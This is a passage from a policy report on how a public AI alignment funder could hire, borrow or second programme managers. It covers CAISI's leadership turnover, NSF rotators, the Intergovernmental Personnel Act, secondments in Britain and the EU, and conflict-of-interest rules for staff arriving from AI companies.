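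Turnover at CAISI has been more political. Chris Fall, who had run the US Energy Department's Office of Science, became director in late April 2026 after the administration dropped its first choice, Collin Burns. Fall resigned in July after about three months (Mitchell, 2026, *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns*). Arvind Raman, who already ran the centre's parent agency, NIST, became acting director. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November, reported that CAISI still had no permanent leader.

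It isn't clear why Fall resigned, but he may never have had full control of the centre. At about the time he was appointed, the Commerce Secretary invited two White House officials to help manage it, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to the same two people. Two unnamed former officials then told the Associated Press that CAISI had been instructed to report informally to a White House office.

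Critics of the new arrangement worry that political officials could change or play down CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. CAISI had already stopped publishing its test reports by August, so outsiders would find it hard to tell if this happened.

Others think the move could give a very small centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The Associated Press puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. A White House official explained the move by saying that poor coordination with the Commerce Department showed CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI.

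Both views may be right. Test results that go straight to the president's advisers could affect policy more, and the people who produced them could still have less freedom to publish anything unwelcome. Neither news report says that anyone has altered a finding. Publication is probably the best thing to watch. If CAISI starts releasing its reports again, including some that embarrass AI companies, the critics' case will be much weaker.

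The same arrangement could do more harm at a funder than at CAISI, which tests models and doesn't award grants, because a research programme takes years and a test takes weeks. A programme manager who answered informally to a political office might have to change priorities several times before the first grants ended.

### Who applies for a short or insecure post

ARIA's experience suggests that a fixed term doesn't by itself put off good candidates. Its first call for programme directors was heavily oversubscribed, and 330 people applied in 2025 to succeed Gur, whose job is also term-limited. Clifford had worried that eight directors might produce only four programmes, but they launched seven. None of this shows who decided not to apply, and most of ARIA's fields have many more senior researchers than alignment does.

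A short post appeals most to people who have something to go back to or have just finished something. A professor on leave can return to a permanent job. Suraj Bramhavar came to ARIA from a start-up where he'd had to trade long-term impact against near-term profit, and he saw the post partly as a good place to find his next research idea. A researcher whose company shares have vested can afford a few years on a lower salary.

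The same post is much less attractive to someone still building a career. A junior academic may lose three years of publications just before their university decides whether to keep them on. A researcher abroad has to move a family for a job that could end soon after the children have settled. Company employees with unvested shares also lose out financially from a short stay, as the earlier pay example showed.

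A manager who takes nine months of parental leave during a three-year term could lose more than a third of the 24 months available for supervising grants. Some people who expect to have children will therefore not apply. The funder can fix this at little cost by extending the contract by the length of the leave.

Job insecurity probably deters more people than a short fixed term, because people can't plan for it as they can for a known end date. The researcher in the pay example would forfeit £400,000 of unvested shares on leaving the company. If the new job lasted only as long as Fall's, the loss would be more than £130,000 for each month in government. The people most willing to take that risk have private wealth, political allies or a permanent government post to return to, and there is no reason to expect them to have the best research taste.

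For a new alignment programme, a three-year contract with a possible two-year extension seems better than either a 24-month appointment or a permanent job. The funder should decide on the extension by about month 21, when it would otherwise need to advertise for a successor. It should also promise several months' pay if a reorganisation ends the job early, so that the manager has time to find another research job.

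## Secondments, fellowships and other borrowed staff

A researcher who won't give up a permanent job may still agree to spend a year or two in government if their employer will lend them. These arrangements differ mainly in who pays the person, who legally employs them and whose rules they follow. Pay affects whether they can afford to come, the legal employer can usually call them back, and the rules determine which grants they may handle.

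| Arrangement | Who pays | Who employs | Whose rules apply | Usual limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Home institution; the agency may repay all, some or none of the cost | Usually the home institution | Federal conflict-of-interest law and the home institution's policies | Two years, plus up to two more |
| US Tech Force | Federal agency | Federal agency | Federal law | Two years |
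| US defence exchange | Company | Company | Most federal conflict-of-interest law, with extra limits on official decisions | Two years, up to four in total |
| Secondment to AISI | Negotiated; the department often repays the home employer | Home employer | Civil service conduct rules and the home contract | Commonly two years |
| Seconded national expert in the EU | Home employer pays the salary; the Commission usually pays allowances | Home employer | Commission secondment rules and the home contract | Two years, usually up to four in total |
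| Charity-funded fellow in the US | Charity, often through a fellowship body | Fellowship body or host | Federal law in agencies; congressional rules in Congress | One or two years |

### The Intergovernmental Personnel Act

The main American route, which dates from 1970, lets federal agencies exchange staff with universities, state and local governments, and some non-profits. According to OPM's guide for agencies, *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, an agency doesn't need central approval for each loan. It signs a written agreement with the employee and the lending organisation, and the two organisations negotiate who pays. Most people NSF borrows this way stay on their home institution's payroll.

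*Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006), part of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires borrowed staff to have spent at least 90 days in a career position at their home organisation. This probably excludes many postdoctoral researchers, who are on temporary contracts. After four continuous years on loan, staff must return to their home organisation for at least 12 months. Either organisation can end the loan at any time, and it ends automatically if the person leaves their home organisation.

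Under the Act, universities and federally funded research centres can lend staff. A non-profit can do so only if one of its main functions is providing research, advice or similar services to governments or universities. LawAI thinks that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety non-profits, would probably qualify. Companies don't qualify, even public benefit corporations such as Anthropic, so the Act excludes the employers whose salaries are hardest to match. OpenAI's position is unclear because it has both non-profit and for-profit parts.

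The first time a small non-profit lends someone to government, the process is likely to be slow. An agency has to certify that the organisation is eligible, and it can't do this until there is a particular person to borrow. The certification is then permanent, and other agencies can rely on it.

Borrowed staff may lead projects and assign work, but they can't appraise, discipline or reward federal employees. A borrowed programme manager could therefore recommend grants but would need a federal colleague to manage the team. OPM also tells agencies not to offer borrowed staff permanent jobs or use the Act to help people change careers, so a funder can't openly treat a loan as a trial period.

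### The National Science Foundation's rotators

NSF has borrowed scientists on a large scale for decades and calls them "rotators". Its experience is more relevant here than that of bodies that test models, because NSF is a funder. According to NSF's *Rotator Program*, rotators organise review panels, recommend awards and may help design programmes. In 2012 they held about 31% of NSF's programme director posts. At five other science agencies, borrowed staff made up less than 1% of the workforce.

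The NSF Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Cost Associated with NSF's Use of Intergovernmental Personnel Act Assignees* (2013) compared 184 full-time rotators with permanent staff in similar jobs. The rotators cost $6.7 million a year more, or about $36,000 each. Higher salaries accounted for about $16,400 of the difference per person, living costs for $7,800, research trips for $5,900 and benefits for $4,300. The money came from programme budgets, which left less for grants. Rotators could also spend up to 50 working days a year on their own research, and 93% took part.

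NSF can pay rotators more than it can pay its own employees. Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that 63 of 162 rotators had salaries above the $187,000 limit for senior executives in 2017 (*A Workforce Strategy and Evaluation of Results Could Improve Use of Rotating*, 2018). Those 63 earned about $224,000 on average, and 36 of them worked in the computing or engineering directorates. So a US funder can already match a well-paid alignment professor's salary without a new law, provided the professor remains a university employee.

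It is harder to say whether rotators make better decisions. GAO found that NSF hadn't fully evaluated what they contributed. NSF's *IPA Rotator Study* (2022) later credited them with making the agency's workforce more diverse and strengthening its ties with institutions around the country, but neither benefit is evidence that rotators choose better research.

#### Conflicts and weak controls

Most rotators are active researchers, and many have NSF grants of their own. *NSF Controls to Mitigate IPA Conflicts of Interest* (2017), by the NSF Office of Inspector General, examined how the agency kept rotators away from decisions that could benefit them. The agency's grants database displayed a warning when rotators opened files connected to their own past proposals, but they could click past it. When auditors asked three rotators to try, all three got into the files. One, a division director,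 could read the confidential reviews of her own proposal.

The auditors also found that three rotators had submitted proposals for new work while at NSF, which its rules forbid. NSF funded two of the proposals, including one for $783,506 on the day the rotator left. Its lawyers regarded two of the three as continuations of earlier work, which the rules allow. These findings don't prove favouritism. NSF declined to change access to the database because it considered the risk very low, but a small alignment funder could block each person's access to files in which they have an interest.

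#### Losing the rotators

By October 2024, about 300 of NSF's 2,000 staff were non-federal, according to the NSF Office of Inspector General's *Review of NSF's Use of Non-Federal Employees in Supervisory Positions* (2025). Rotators held half of the division director posts and six of the eight posts leading directorates. Many were supervising federal employees, although OPM had made clear in 2022 that they weren't allowed to. Zhang reported in *NSF Elevates Career Staff to Lead Directorates* (2026) that NSF has since moved them out of those roles.

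A much bigger change came in 2025, when NSF's *Workforce Restructuring Actions* (2025) announced a cut in the agency's temporary staff from 368 to a target of 70. Harvey and Hiar's *'Handcuffed': NSF travel freeze threatens to drive out talent* (2025) found that a travel freeze that April had already threatened to drive rotators away. By February 2026, NSF had about 1,300 staff in total, 35% fewer than a year earlier. Its chief management officer considered that too few, according to Inside Higher Ed's *NSF Plans to Boost Staffing, Halve Grant Solicitations* (2026).

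NSF also lost permanent staff, mostly through voluntary schemes. But an agency can lose borrowed experts particularly quickly, because it only has to let their agreements expire.

### The ban on outside pay

A US agency can't solve its pay problem by asking a company or charity to top up an official's salary. Section 209 of Title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime for an executive-branch employee to accept outside pay for doing a government job, and for anyone to provide it. If OpenAI added $200,000 to a CAISI researcher's salary, the company and the researcher would normally both be breaking the law.

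The Intergovernmental Personnel Act makes loans possible by letting the home institution keep paying its employee. Section 209 also doesn't apply to officials who work without government pay, or to special government employees, who serve for no more than 130 days in a year. A company could therefore keep paying a researcher who joined an agency as an unpaid expert. But both kinds of post suit advisers better than programme managers, because of the limits described earlier.

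Officials can also stay in a former employer's pension, profit-sharing or stock bonus plan. A researcher who leaves a company may therefore keep some benefits, but shares in an AI company create separate conflicts of interest.

An AI company could also pay a departing researcher a lump sum for lost shares before the researcher joins the government. In *Crandon v. United States* (1990), a case about Boeing employees who left for government jobs, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that section 209 doesn't cover severance paid before government employment begins, even if its purpose is to encourage the move. After such a payment, federal ethics rules might require the researcher to stand aside from matters involving that company for two years. This might matter little for a programme manager who funds only universities, but it would matter much more if the company's researchers often applied for grants.

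### Postings from companies

In December 2025, OPM launched the US Tech Force, which aimed to bring about 1,000 technologists into federal agencies for two years. Around 25 companies partnered with it, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Most of the planned recruits were early in their careers and would be ordinary federal employees, not company staff on loan, earning roughly $150,000 to $200,000. The partners offered training, agreed to consider recruits for jobs afterwards and could nominate experienced managers to take leave and serve.

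Press reports at the launch said that managers on leave wouldn't have to sell their company shares. Scott Kupor, OPM's director, didn't expect conflicts of interest to stop people from joining. About 25,000 people had expressed interest within roughly a week, a sign of demand for federal technology jobs at this level of pay. But the scheme is mainly for people who build software and data systems, so an alignment funder might find a good engineer through it, but probably not someone to choose its grants.

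Defence exchanges are closer to true secondments. The Department of Defense can take a company's employee for between three months and two years, extendable to four years in total, while the company keeps paying them. DARPA belongs to the department, so in principle it could borrow an alignment researcher from Anthropic this way. However, people on these exchanges may do "inherently governmental" work only if the defence secretary requests it in writing, and deciding who receives public money generally counts as such work. They also can't see other firms' trade secrets that would be valuable to their employer, which could prevent them from reviewing rival companies' proposals.

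LawAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy suggest extending the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to companies that employ AI security specialists, with safeguards against undue influence. Their proposal is meant for crises, and the case for using it in grant-making is weaker. A company would be paying the person who decided whether the public should fund research into its own models' failures. Even if that person stood aside from individual applications, the company would still have influence over the programme's agenda.

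### Secondments in Britain and the EU

Britain has no general ban like section 209, so most of the terms are negotiable. The AI Security Institute accepts people on secondment and warns them that their benefits may differ from those of direct employees. The taskforce that preceded the institute used the same route in 2023, when Yarin Gal, a machine-learning academic at Oxford, became its research director while keeping his university post.

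The company researcher in the earlier pay example would give up £522,000 by spending two years at AISI. On secondment, they would lose nothing if the company kept paying their salary and their shares kept vesting. AISI could reimburse the company for what it would have paid a direct employee. But the researcher would then rely on the company for more than half their income while advising on research that might affect that company. A secondment from a university is much easier to defend for a grant-making post.

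The EU AI Office can take seconded national experts, who are usually officials from member states' public bodies. Universities and public research organisations can also lend staff in some cases, but companies can't. The home employer keeps paying the salary, and the Commission normally adds a daily allowance. This could make the AI Office's low pay scales less of an obstacle, because a well-paid academic would keep their salary. But seconded experts can't take management posts or commit the Commission on their own, so a permanent official would still have to approve their decisions.

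### Fellows paid by charities

A charity can fund a staff loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act by giving the money to the lending organisation, even though most agencies can't accept such gifts themselves. The 90-day rule still applies, so a fellowship body can't lend someone to an agency until it has employed them for 90 days. Section 209 covers only the executive branch, so charities have more freedom to support fellows in Congress.

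This practice became controversial in October 2023, when Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. The foundation, funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, paid for them through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that recruits and trains the fellows. Critics argued that the foundation was using the fellows to focus lawmakers on speculative catastrophes rather than existing harms such as discrimination. Some also thought that the rules it favoured would help leading AI companies, and pointed to its personal and financial ties to Anthropic.

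Horizon replied that it didn't direct its fellows' work, that host offices chose whom to take, and that donors had no say in selection or placement. That answers the accusation that donors gave fellows instructions, but it is a weaker answer to the worry that donors can shape policy by deciding which kind of expert is available for free. Safety donors weren't the only ones with this kind of influence. That December, Politico reported that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were helping to pay for AI fellows in Congress through the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

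Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, and Horizon has continued to place fellows. The disagreement remains much the same in 2026. There still seems to be no public example of a safety donor telling a fellow what to recommend, but the concern about who gets to take part in policy discussions doesn't depend on such an example.

The problem would be more serious at a government alignment funder than in a congressional office. Coefficient Giving is one of the field's largest donors, so a programme manager paid with its money would regularly assess groups the charity had already backed, and sometimes decide whether the government should help fund them. The government funder could reduce this risk by taking charity-funded fellows only as reviewers or technical assistants, and by publishing who pays them.

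### Borrowing a university researcher for two years

Suppose a US funder borrows an alignment professor under terms like NSF's. The professor earns $230,000 a year, and benefits add 31%, the average rate for rotators in the 2013 audit. The university pays 10% of salary and benefits, as NSF began to require in 2017. Living costs of $25,000 a year and 12 trips home at $700 each are invented for the example.

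| | One year | Two years |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | $230,000 | $460,000 |
| Benefits | $71,300 | $142,600 |
| University's share | −$30,130 | −$60,260 |
| Living costs | $25,000 | $50,000 |
| Trips home | $8,400 | $16,800 |
| **Cost to the agency** | **$304,570** | **$609,140** |

A permanent employee on $197,200, with benefits at 26% and a single $15,000 move, would cost about $512,000 over the same period, which is about $97,000 less than the loan. If the professor spent 50 days a year on their own research, the agency would get about 170 working days a year instead of 220. The loan would cost around $1,800 per working day, compared with $1,200 for a permanent employee who took no research time. Still, the professor might never have accepted a permanent job at $197,200.

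The professor's own research suffers too. Before arriving, they would have to hand their role as lead investigator on NSF grants to a colleague. They couldn't propose new work to the agency for two years, though they could seek extensions to projects it already funded. They could apply again the day after leaving, but for a year someone else would have to negotiate with the agency for them. If the agency took six months to decide, their first new NSF grant would begin about 30 months after the loan started. A professor with several doctoral students would need to find other money for them well before that.

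The professor must also stand aside from any proposal from their own university or an organisation they have agreed to join, and from any proposal in which they, a close relative or a business partner has a financial interest. The agency's ethics officials would probably add proposals from recent co-authors and former students, because outsiders could reasonably doubt the professor's impartiality.

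In a round of 40 proposals, four might come from the professor's university, seven from recent co-authors and two from former students. Someone else would have to decide those 13, about a third of the total. A panel could swap reviewers. This is a bigger problem in the DARPA model, because the funder has appointed one person for their judgement and can't use it on a third of the applications, perhaps including some of the best. The funder should therefore use the previous round's applicants to estimate likely conflicts before it signs the agreement, and name a qualified substitute.

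### When borrowing beats hiring

Borrowing staff works best when the job is temporary. A funder might need a cryptography specialist for one funding call, or someone to run a programme while it recruits a permanent manager. Borrowing is also a good way to get a senior academic who earns more than the federal pay limit and would not resign from a university. The arrangements can take months, so borrowing helps in an emergency only if the funder already has a standard agreement with a few universities.

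A two-year loan, like any other two-year term, ends before a new programme does. An extension to four years would cover the whole programme, but the university would have to agree, and it could still recall the professor halfway through. If the funder replaces one borrowed manager with another, each change requires a handover, and the funder may end up with no one on staff who remembers why it chose its projects.

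Borrowing staff also takes them from organisations that may need them more. METR is one of the few independent groups that test models, and lending out its best judge of research for two years could weaken it. A large university can cover a professor's teaching much more easily.

A funder that can pay for one permanent post and one secondment should usually make the programme manager permanent and borrow the deputy. The deputy can bring recent research experience, and can decide cases where the manager has a conflict of interest, provided the two come from different institutions and research groups. If the deputy's home institution recalls them, the programme can continue under the same manager.

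## Conflicts of interest when staff arrive from AI companies

A researcher who resigns from an AI company may still own part of it. Anthropic (2026) listed on the stock market in November 2026 at $83 a share. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) gives a reported total of $232 billion for the holdings of the company's roughly 5,300 employees. That averages nearly $44 million each, although a few early employees probably hold much of the total. A former employee who holds a small fraction of that average and joins a public funder may soon have to decide whether the company, or a university group working with it, should get a grant.

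### What can go wrong

A programme manager with shares in an AI company has a reason to turn down a university group that asks for $500,000 to show that the company's method of monitoring its models misses some kinds of deception. That reason is weaker if the company is worth over $1 trillion, because one paper is unlikely to move its share price. But research findings can lead to regulation, and the rejected group would have good grounds for suspicion whatever the manager's motives.

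A manager's loyalty to former colleagues is hard to detect. The manager may accept a vague plan from a former colleague that they would reject from a stranger. Some of this leniency reflects useful knowledge of which colleagues finish what they start. A manager who left on bad terms may instead be biased against the company.

Adopting a company's view of which research matters probably affects more of a recruit's decisions than owning its shares or having friends there. Someone who has spent five years improving a company's training methods may sincerely think that mathematical theory adds little to safety. They would gain nothing by rejecting the theorists and might never have met them. Resolution's founders see company research as narrow, and a manager could make a public programme narrow in the same way without breaking any rule.

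The law is strict about shares, limits dealings with a former employer for a year or two, and doesn't count a scientific opinion as a conflict of interest.

### The American rules

Section 208 of Title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime for federal officials to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter that would directly and predictably affect their own financial interests. A recommendation counts as taking part, so a programme manager can't avoid the rule by leaving the signature to a superior. The rule also covers the financial interests of a spouse or minor child, so a manager married to an OpenAI researcher may have a conflict even after selling all their own shares. The maximum penalty is a year in prison, or five years if the official acted wilfully.

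#### Small holdings

Regulations exempt small holdings in listed companies. Officials may own up to $15,000 of shares in the parties to a matter, such as grant applicants, and up to $25,000 in affected companies that aren't parties. For a general matter such as an industry-wide rule, the limits are $25,000 in any one company and $50,000 in all affected companies combined. Holdings in diversified investment funds are exempt whatever their value.

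The $15,000 exemption doesn't apply to shares in private companies. Anthropic's shares closed at $88.30 on 20 November, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), so the exemption would have covered about 170 of them. Before the listing, it covered none. OpenAI is still private, so a single share in it can create a conflict.

Shares that a researcher forfeits on resigning don't create a conflict of interest. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic two months before his equity would have vested, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quoted him as saying he had nothing left to gain from the company's valuation.

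#### The former employer

Even after an official sells the shares, a separate ethics regulation applies. If an organisation they worked for within the past year is a party to a matter, and a reasonable person would question their impartiality, the official should stand aside unless the agency authorises them to take part. The agency considers how important the official's role is, how sensitive the matter is and how hard it would be to reassign the work.

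President Biden required political appointees to stay out of matters involving their former employers for two years, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The order did not cover programme managers in ordinary federal jobs, who have a one-year limit.

The regulation mainly covers ties to organisations, so it does little about loyalty to people. If a former colleague has left the company to start a non-profit, the manager can usually assess that colleague's application straight away. Ethics officials can still ask the manager to stand aside if the friendship is close enough to raise doubts, but somebody has to tell them about the friendship.

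#### Unusual leaving payments

A special leaving payment can extend the restriction to two years from the date of the payment. This applies if the company decides to pay more than $10,000 after learning that the employee may join the government, and the payment isn't part of an established pay or benefits scheme.

A one-off payment for lost shares, like the severance that the Supreme Court allowed in the Boeing case, would usually trigger the restriction. So would letting one departing researcher's shares vest early as a favour. A company could probably avoid the restriction by adopting a standing policy for everyone who leaves for public service, before anyone asks to use it.

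#### Waivers

An agency can waive section 208 in writing if the official has fully disclosed the interest and the agency decides the interest isn't substantial enough to affect the integrity of the official's work. The test is easier to meet for special government employees on advisory committees, because the agency may weigh its need for their expertise against the conflict.

In 2025 the White House granted David Sacks, its adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, waivers to work on policy for both industries after he had sold some of his technology investments and kept others. Senator Elizabeth Warren and others criticised the arrangement. A waiver protects an official from prosecution, but rejected applicants may still doubt that the official's decision was fair.

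#### Tax on forced sales

Officials who have to sell shares can postpone the capital gains tax. Under section 1043 of the tax code, the Office of Government Ethics can issue a "certificate of divestiture" before the sale. The official then has 60 days from the sale to put the proceeds into US government securities or approved diversified funds, and pays the postponed tax only when they sell those. The certificate doesn't postpone the income tax due when shares vest. It isn't available to special government employees, or to people who sell before they join the government.

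### The British and European rules

Britain relies much more on the department's judgement. It has no general monetary threshold for shareholdings and no fixed period during which officials must stand aside from matters involving a former employer. The Civil Service Management Code requires officials to declare any of their own or their close family's shareholdings that they could use their official position to benefit. They must follow the department's instructions on whether to keep, sell or otherwise manage the shares. The civil service's code of conduct also forbids officials to use their position to further their own or anyone else's private interests. A breach is normally a disciplinary matter, although serious abuse of office can be a crime.

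This flexibility suits a funder that wants to hire one unusual person. A department could let a researcher keep shares they can't yet sell, and give every decision about the company to someone else. But the arrangement depends on a line manager who understands the field well enough to spot an indirect conflict, such as one involving a university group that relies on access to the company's models. British officials also have no equivalent of the American tax deferral, so those told to sell their shares can face an immediate tax bill.

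Anthropic is one of the backers of AISI's Alignment Project, so a recruit from Anthropic could deal with their former employer as a fellow funder as well as through applicants who work with it. Standing aside from the company's own applications wouldn't keep the recruit out of a meeting where the backers discuss what the next round should fund.

The EU's Staff Regulations apply to the AI Office's contract staff as well as to permanent officials. Before hiring someone, the Commission must check for personal interests that could impair their independence. Once in post, staff can't handle matters in which they have such an interest. They also can't keep a holding large enough to threaten their independence in a company that the Commission regulates or deals with. The AI Office regulates OpenAI and Anthropic, so this rule clearly matters for staff who own shares in either, but the regulations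 don't say how large a holding is too large.

The EU AI Act also provides for a scientific panel, whose members advise the AI Office and can alert it to dangerous models. Members must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and they must publish a declaration of interests. This excludes researchers who still work for AI companies. The rule is reasonable for part-time advisers, because the office can choose up to 60 of them, but it is too strict for a funder that wants one excellent programme manager.

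The panel doesn't award grants. Horizon Europe's rules for the experts who assess grant applications treat employment by an applicant in the previous three years as a possible conflict of interest.

### A programme manager with private shares

In this invented example, a researcher who holds $3 million in vested shares of a private AI company leaves it to run a $20 million alignment programme at a US science agency. The programme's first round attracts 50 applications. Four come from the company, 11 from universities that name its staff as partners, and 35 from applicants with no connection to it.

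#### Selling the shares

Selling the shares would remove the financial conflict, but owners of private shares usually can't sell them freely. The company may have to approve the sale or have the right to buy the shares first, and many employees can sell only in rounds that the company organises. The Decoder reports that Sam Altman announced one such sale for OpenAI employees at $687.69 a share. At that price the researcher would have to sell about 4,400 shares. Someone who has already resigned might not be allowed to take part, so candidates should ask before handing in their notice.

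The researcher could wait for the company to go public. OpenAI expects to be ready to do so in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). But a listing doesn't let staff sell all their shares immediately. Anthropic's staff could sell only 10% of theirs on the first day of trading (Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*). MarketWatch lists four further release dates between December and early February, then more after each set of company results over the next year. Someone who joined the government on the day of the listing could therefore be unable to sell all their shares for much of their first year.

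Share prices can also move sharply in that time. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and had fallen by about a fifth by the end of the second. An official with a deadline for selling may have to sell before the price recovers.

A blind trust wouldn't solve the problem, because until the trustee sold the shares, the researcher would know the trust held them. Giving the shares to charity would end the conflict, but few people will give up $3 million to take a job that pays less.

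The tax deferral is a reason to sell shares after joining government rather than before. If the shares cost the researcher $500,000, a sale would produce a gain of $2.5 million and a federal tax bill of about $595,000, at the top combined rate of 23.8%. A researcher who sold before joining would owe that tax straight away, but one who joined and got a certificate before selling could postpone it. The sensible order is to arrive with the shares, stand aside from anything that affects the company, get the certificate and sell as soon as possible.

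#### Standing aside

While the researcher owns the shares, they must keep out of the company's four applications and any of the 11 partnership applications that would bring the company money. If the company is only offering free access to a model, the financial effect is less clear, but ethics officials would probably still tell the researcher to stand aside. The 15 applications make up 30% of the round, and some could be among the best.

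The other 35 applications can also create a conflict, because the budget is fixed and turning down an unconnected university leaves more money for the company. A cautious lawyer might treat the whole round as one matter and exclude the researcher from all of it. The agency can reduce this risk by putting the 15 connected applications in a separate competition with its own $6 million, run by another official. The researcher would then decide how to spend the remaining $14 million.

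Designing the programme poses less of a conflict of interest if the call is open to universities, non-profits and companies and covers any question in alignment. A call for work on the products of two or three named companies would be much closer to a decision about those companies' interests.

After the sale, the one-year limit still applies to the company. In the earlier three-year example, the limit would expire just as the grants begin, so the recruit could not help choose the company's projects but could supervise them. A special leaving payment would keep the recruit away from those projects for another year, which is half the time left to supervise them.

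| Situation | The company's 4 applications | The 11 with company partners | The 35 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the shares | Stands aside | Stands aside from most or all | Can decide if the competitions are separate |
| Has sold, first year | Stands aside unless authorised | Stands aside if the company is a party; otherwise depends on the link | Can decide |
| Has sold, after the first year | Can usually decide | Can usually decide | Can decide |
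| Has sold, but took a special leaving payment | Stands aside for two years | Stands aside for two years if the company is a party | Can decide |

#### Asking for a waiver

A waiver could in theory let the researcher do the whole job immediately. But an official would have to sign a statement that a $3 million holding was too small to affect the researcher's decisions about that company's applications, and few officials would want to defend that statement to an auditor. A narrower waiver is more realistic. It might let the researcher help plan research that affects all AI companies, while someone else handles this company's applications.

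In this example, the recruit could still do about 70% of the selection work and most of the design and supervision, which is enough to justify the appointment. If two-thirds of the applications were connected with the company, the agency would do better to hire someone else or postpone the appointment until the recruit no longer held the shares.

### Evidence on money and closeness

There seems to be no study of conflicts of interest in alignment funding, but there is good evidence from medicine. Genevieve Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014) examined votes by nearly 1,400 experts who advised the US drug regulator between 1997 and 2011. Experts with a financial interest only in the company whose drug was under review voted in its favour about 63% of the time, compared with 52% for those without such ties. Experts who also had ties to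 its competitors showed no such bias.

Some of that gap may exist because companies seek out experts who already like their products. The pattern is still worrying for alignment, because a researcher who arrives from an AI company typically owns shares in that company but not in its rivals.

Danielle Li studied a subtler kind of closeness in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017). She used data on nearly 100,000 applications to the US National Institutes of Health, which committees of scientists assessed at more than 2,000 meetings. She counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Such a reviewer probably works in the same area, and may favour it as well as understand it.

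The committees had permanent members, who served for several years and had more influence, and temporary ones. To measure favouritism, Li compared applicants with the same number of close reviewers but different numbers of permanent members among those reviewers. These applicants should have been about equally good, so a difference in their success would reflect the influence of the close reviewers.

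Li also needed to know how good the rejected applications were, which Goldstein and Kearney couldn't find out at ARPA-E. She looked for papers that applicants had published on the topic of their application around the time they applied, too early for the grant to have paid for them, and counted their later citations. She could do this whether or not they won, because applicants usually had some results before they asked for money.

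Among applications of the same quality, each additional permanent member who was close to the applicant raised the chance of funding by about 2%. But these members were also better at telling strong applications from weak ones in their area, and this slightly outweighed their bias. Li estimated that excluding them would have reduced the quality of funded research by 2 to 3%.

So a funder shouldn't make a programme manager stand aside just because they come from the same part of the field as an applicant. The manager's knowledge of that part is a large part of why the funder hired them. But the study doesn't support relaxing the rules on shares or former employers. The Institutes already kept reviewers away from applications by their own institutions and close collaborators, so Li was measuring intellectual sympathy, not financial interest.

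The benefit she found was also small, and it came from committees, where other members could resist a reviewer's enthusiasm for their own area. In the DARPA model, a single programme manager decides, with no other members to outvote them. Citations also measure quality less well in alignment, where much important work first appears outside journals. The best way to use the closest expert's knowledge while limiting their bias is probably to ask them for a detailed written assessment and have someone from another part of the field make or check the decision.

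### Collin Burns and CAISI

In April 2026 the US Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to lead CAISI, then dropped him within days. Burns had been a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic. Before that, he led work on a problem close to the lie-detector problem in earlier examples. CAISI tests models and doesn't award grants, but a US alignment funder would want to recruit people with very similar backgrounds.

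Accounts differ on whether Burns had started work. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that Burns was still in the "onboarding process" when the department selected Chris Fall instead. An earlier version of that story described Burns as leaving the centre. The Associated Press story carried by ABC News describes a director who was "hired and then fired within days", and SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that he was in the job for four days. These accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because a new federal employee can be on the payroll while still going through onboarding.

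The administration reportedly asked Burns to resign because he had worked at Anthropic. The trade publication MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, wrote that the request came after the White House realised this. The department said only that it had decided to go in a different direction, and it thanked him for his willingness to serve.

Burns would have had a legal conflict of interest, because Anthropic is one of the main companies whose models CAISI tests. If he had still owned Anthropic shares, he would have had to sell them or stand aside from those tests. Even without shares, he would normally have needed authorisation to work on them for a year after leaving the company. This would have seriously limited him as head of a small centre that deals with only a few companies, although a deputy could have handled Anthropic's models.

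But none of these reports attributes his removal to an ethics ruling or mentions a conflict he had refused to resolve. The political objection is a better explanation. Anthropic had turned down the Pentagon's request for unrestricted use of its technology, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had declared the company a "supply chain risk". Selling shares or standing aside from decisions can't satisfy someone who objects to a candidate's former employer.

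Burns had given up his job at Anthropic and any unvested shares seven months before the company went public. A Commerce official later told Axios that Fall's appointment as his replacement was always meant to be temporary.

A funder should settle the ethics terms in writing and get political approval before asking a candidate to resign. A minister or White House office may still change its mind, but it should know who the candidate last worked for before the job starts.

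Objections to a candidate's background can come from inside an agency too. In March 2024, VentureBeat reported that some staff at NIST were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, to the centre that later became CAISI. They objected to his association with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good it can with limited resources and has put a lot of money into AI safety. NIST appointed him anyway. Like the case against Burns, this was an argument about beliefs and allegiances, which conflict-of-interest law doesn't settle.

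### Industry influence and the loss of expertise

Critics of industry influence think rules on shares leave most of the problem unaddressed. Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee who now runs the messaging service Signal, argued in *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021) that large technology companies shape academic AI research because universities depend on them for computing power and data. If she is right, former company staff who have sold all their shares could still direct public money towards questions that already interest the companies.

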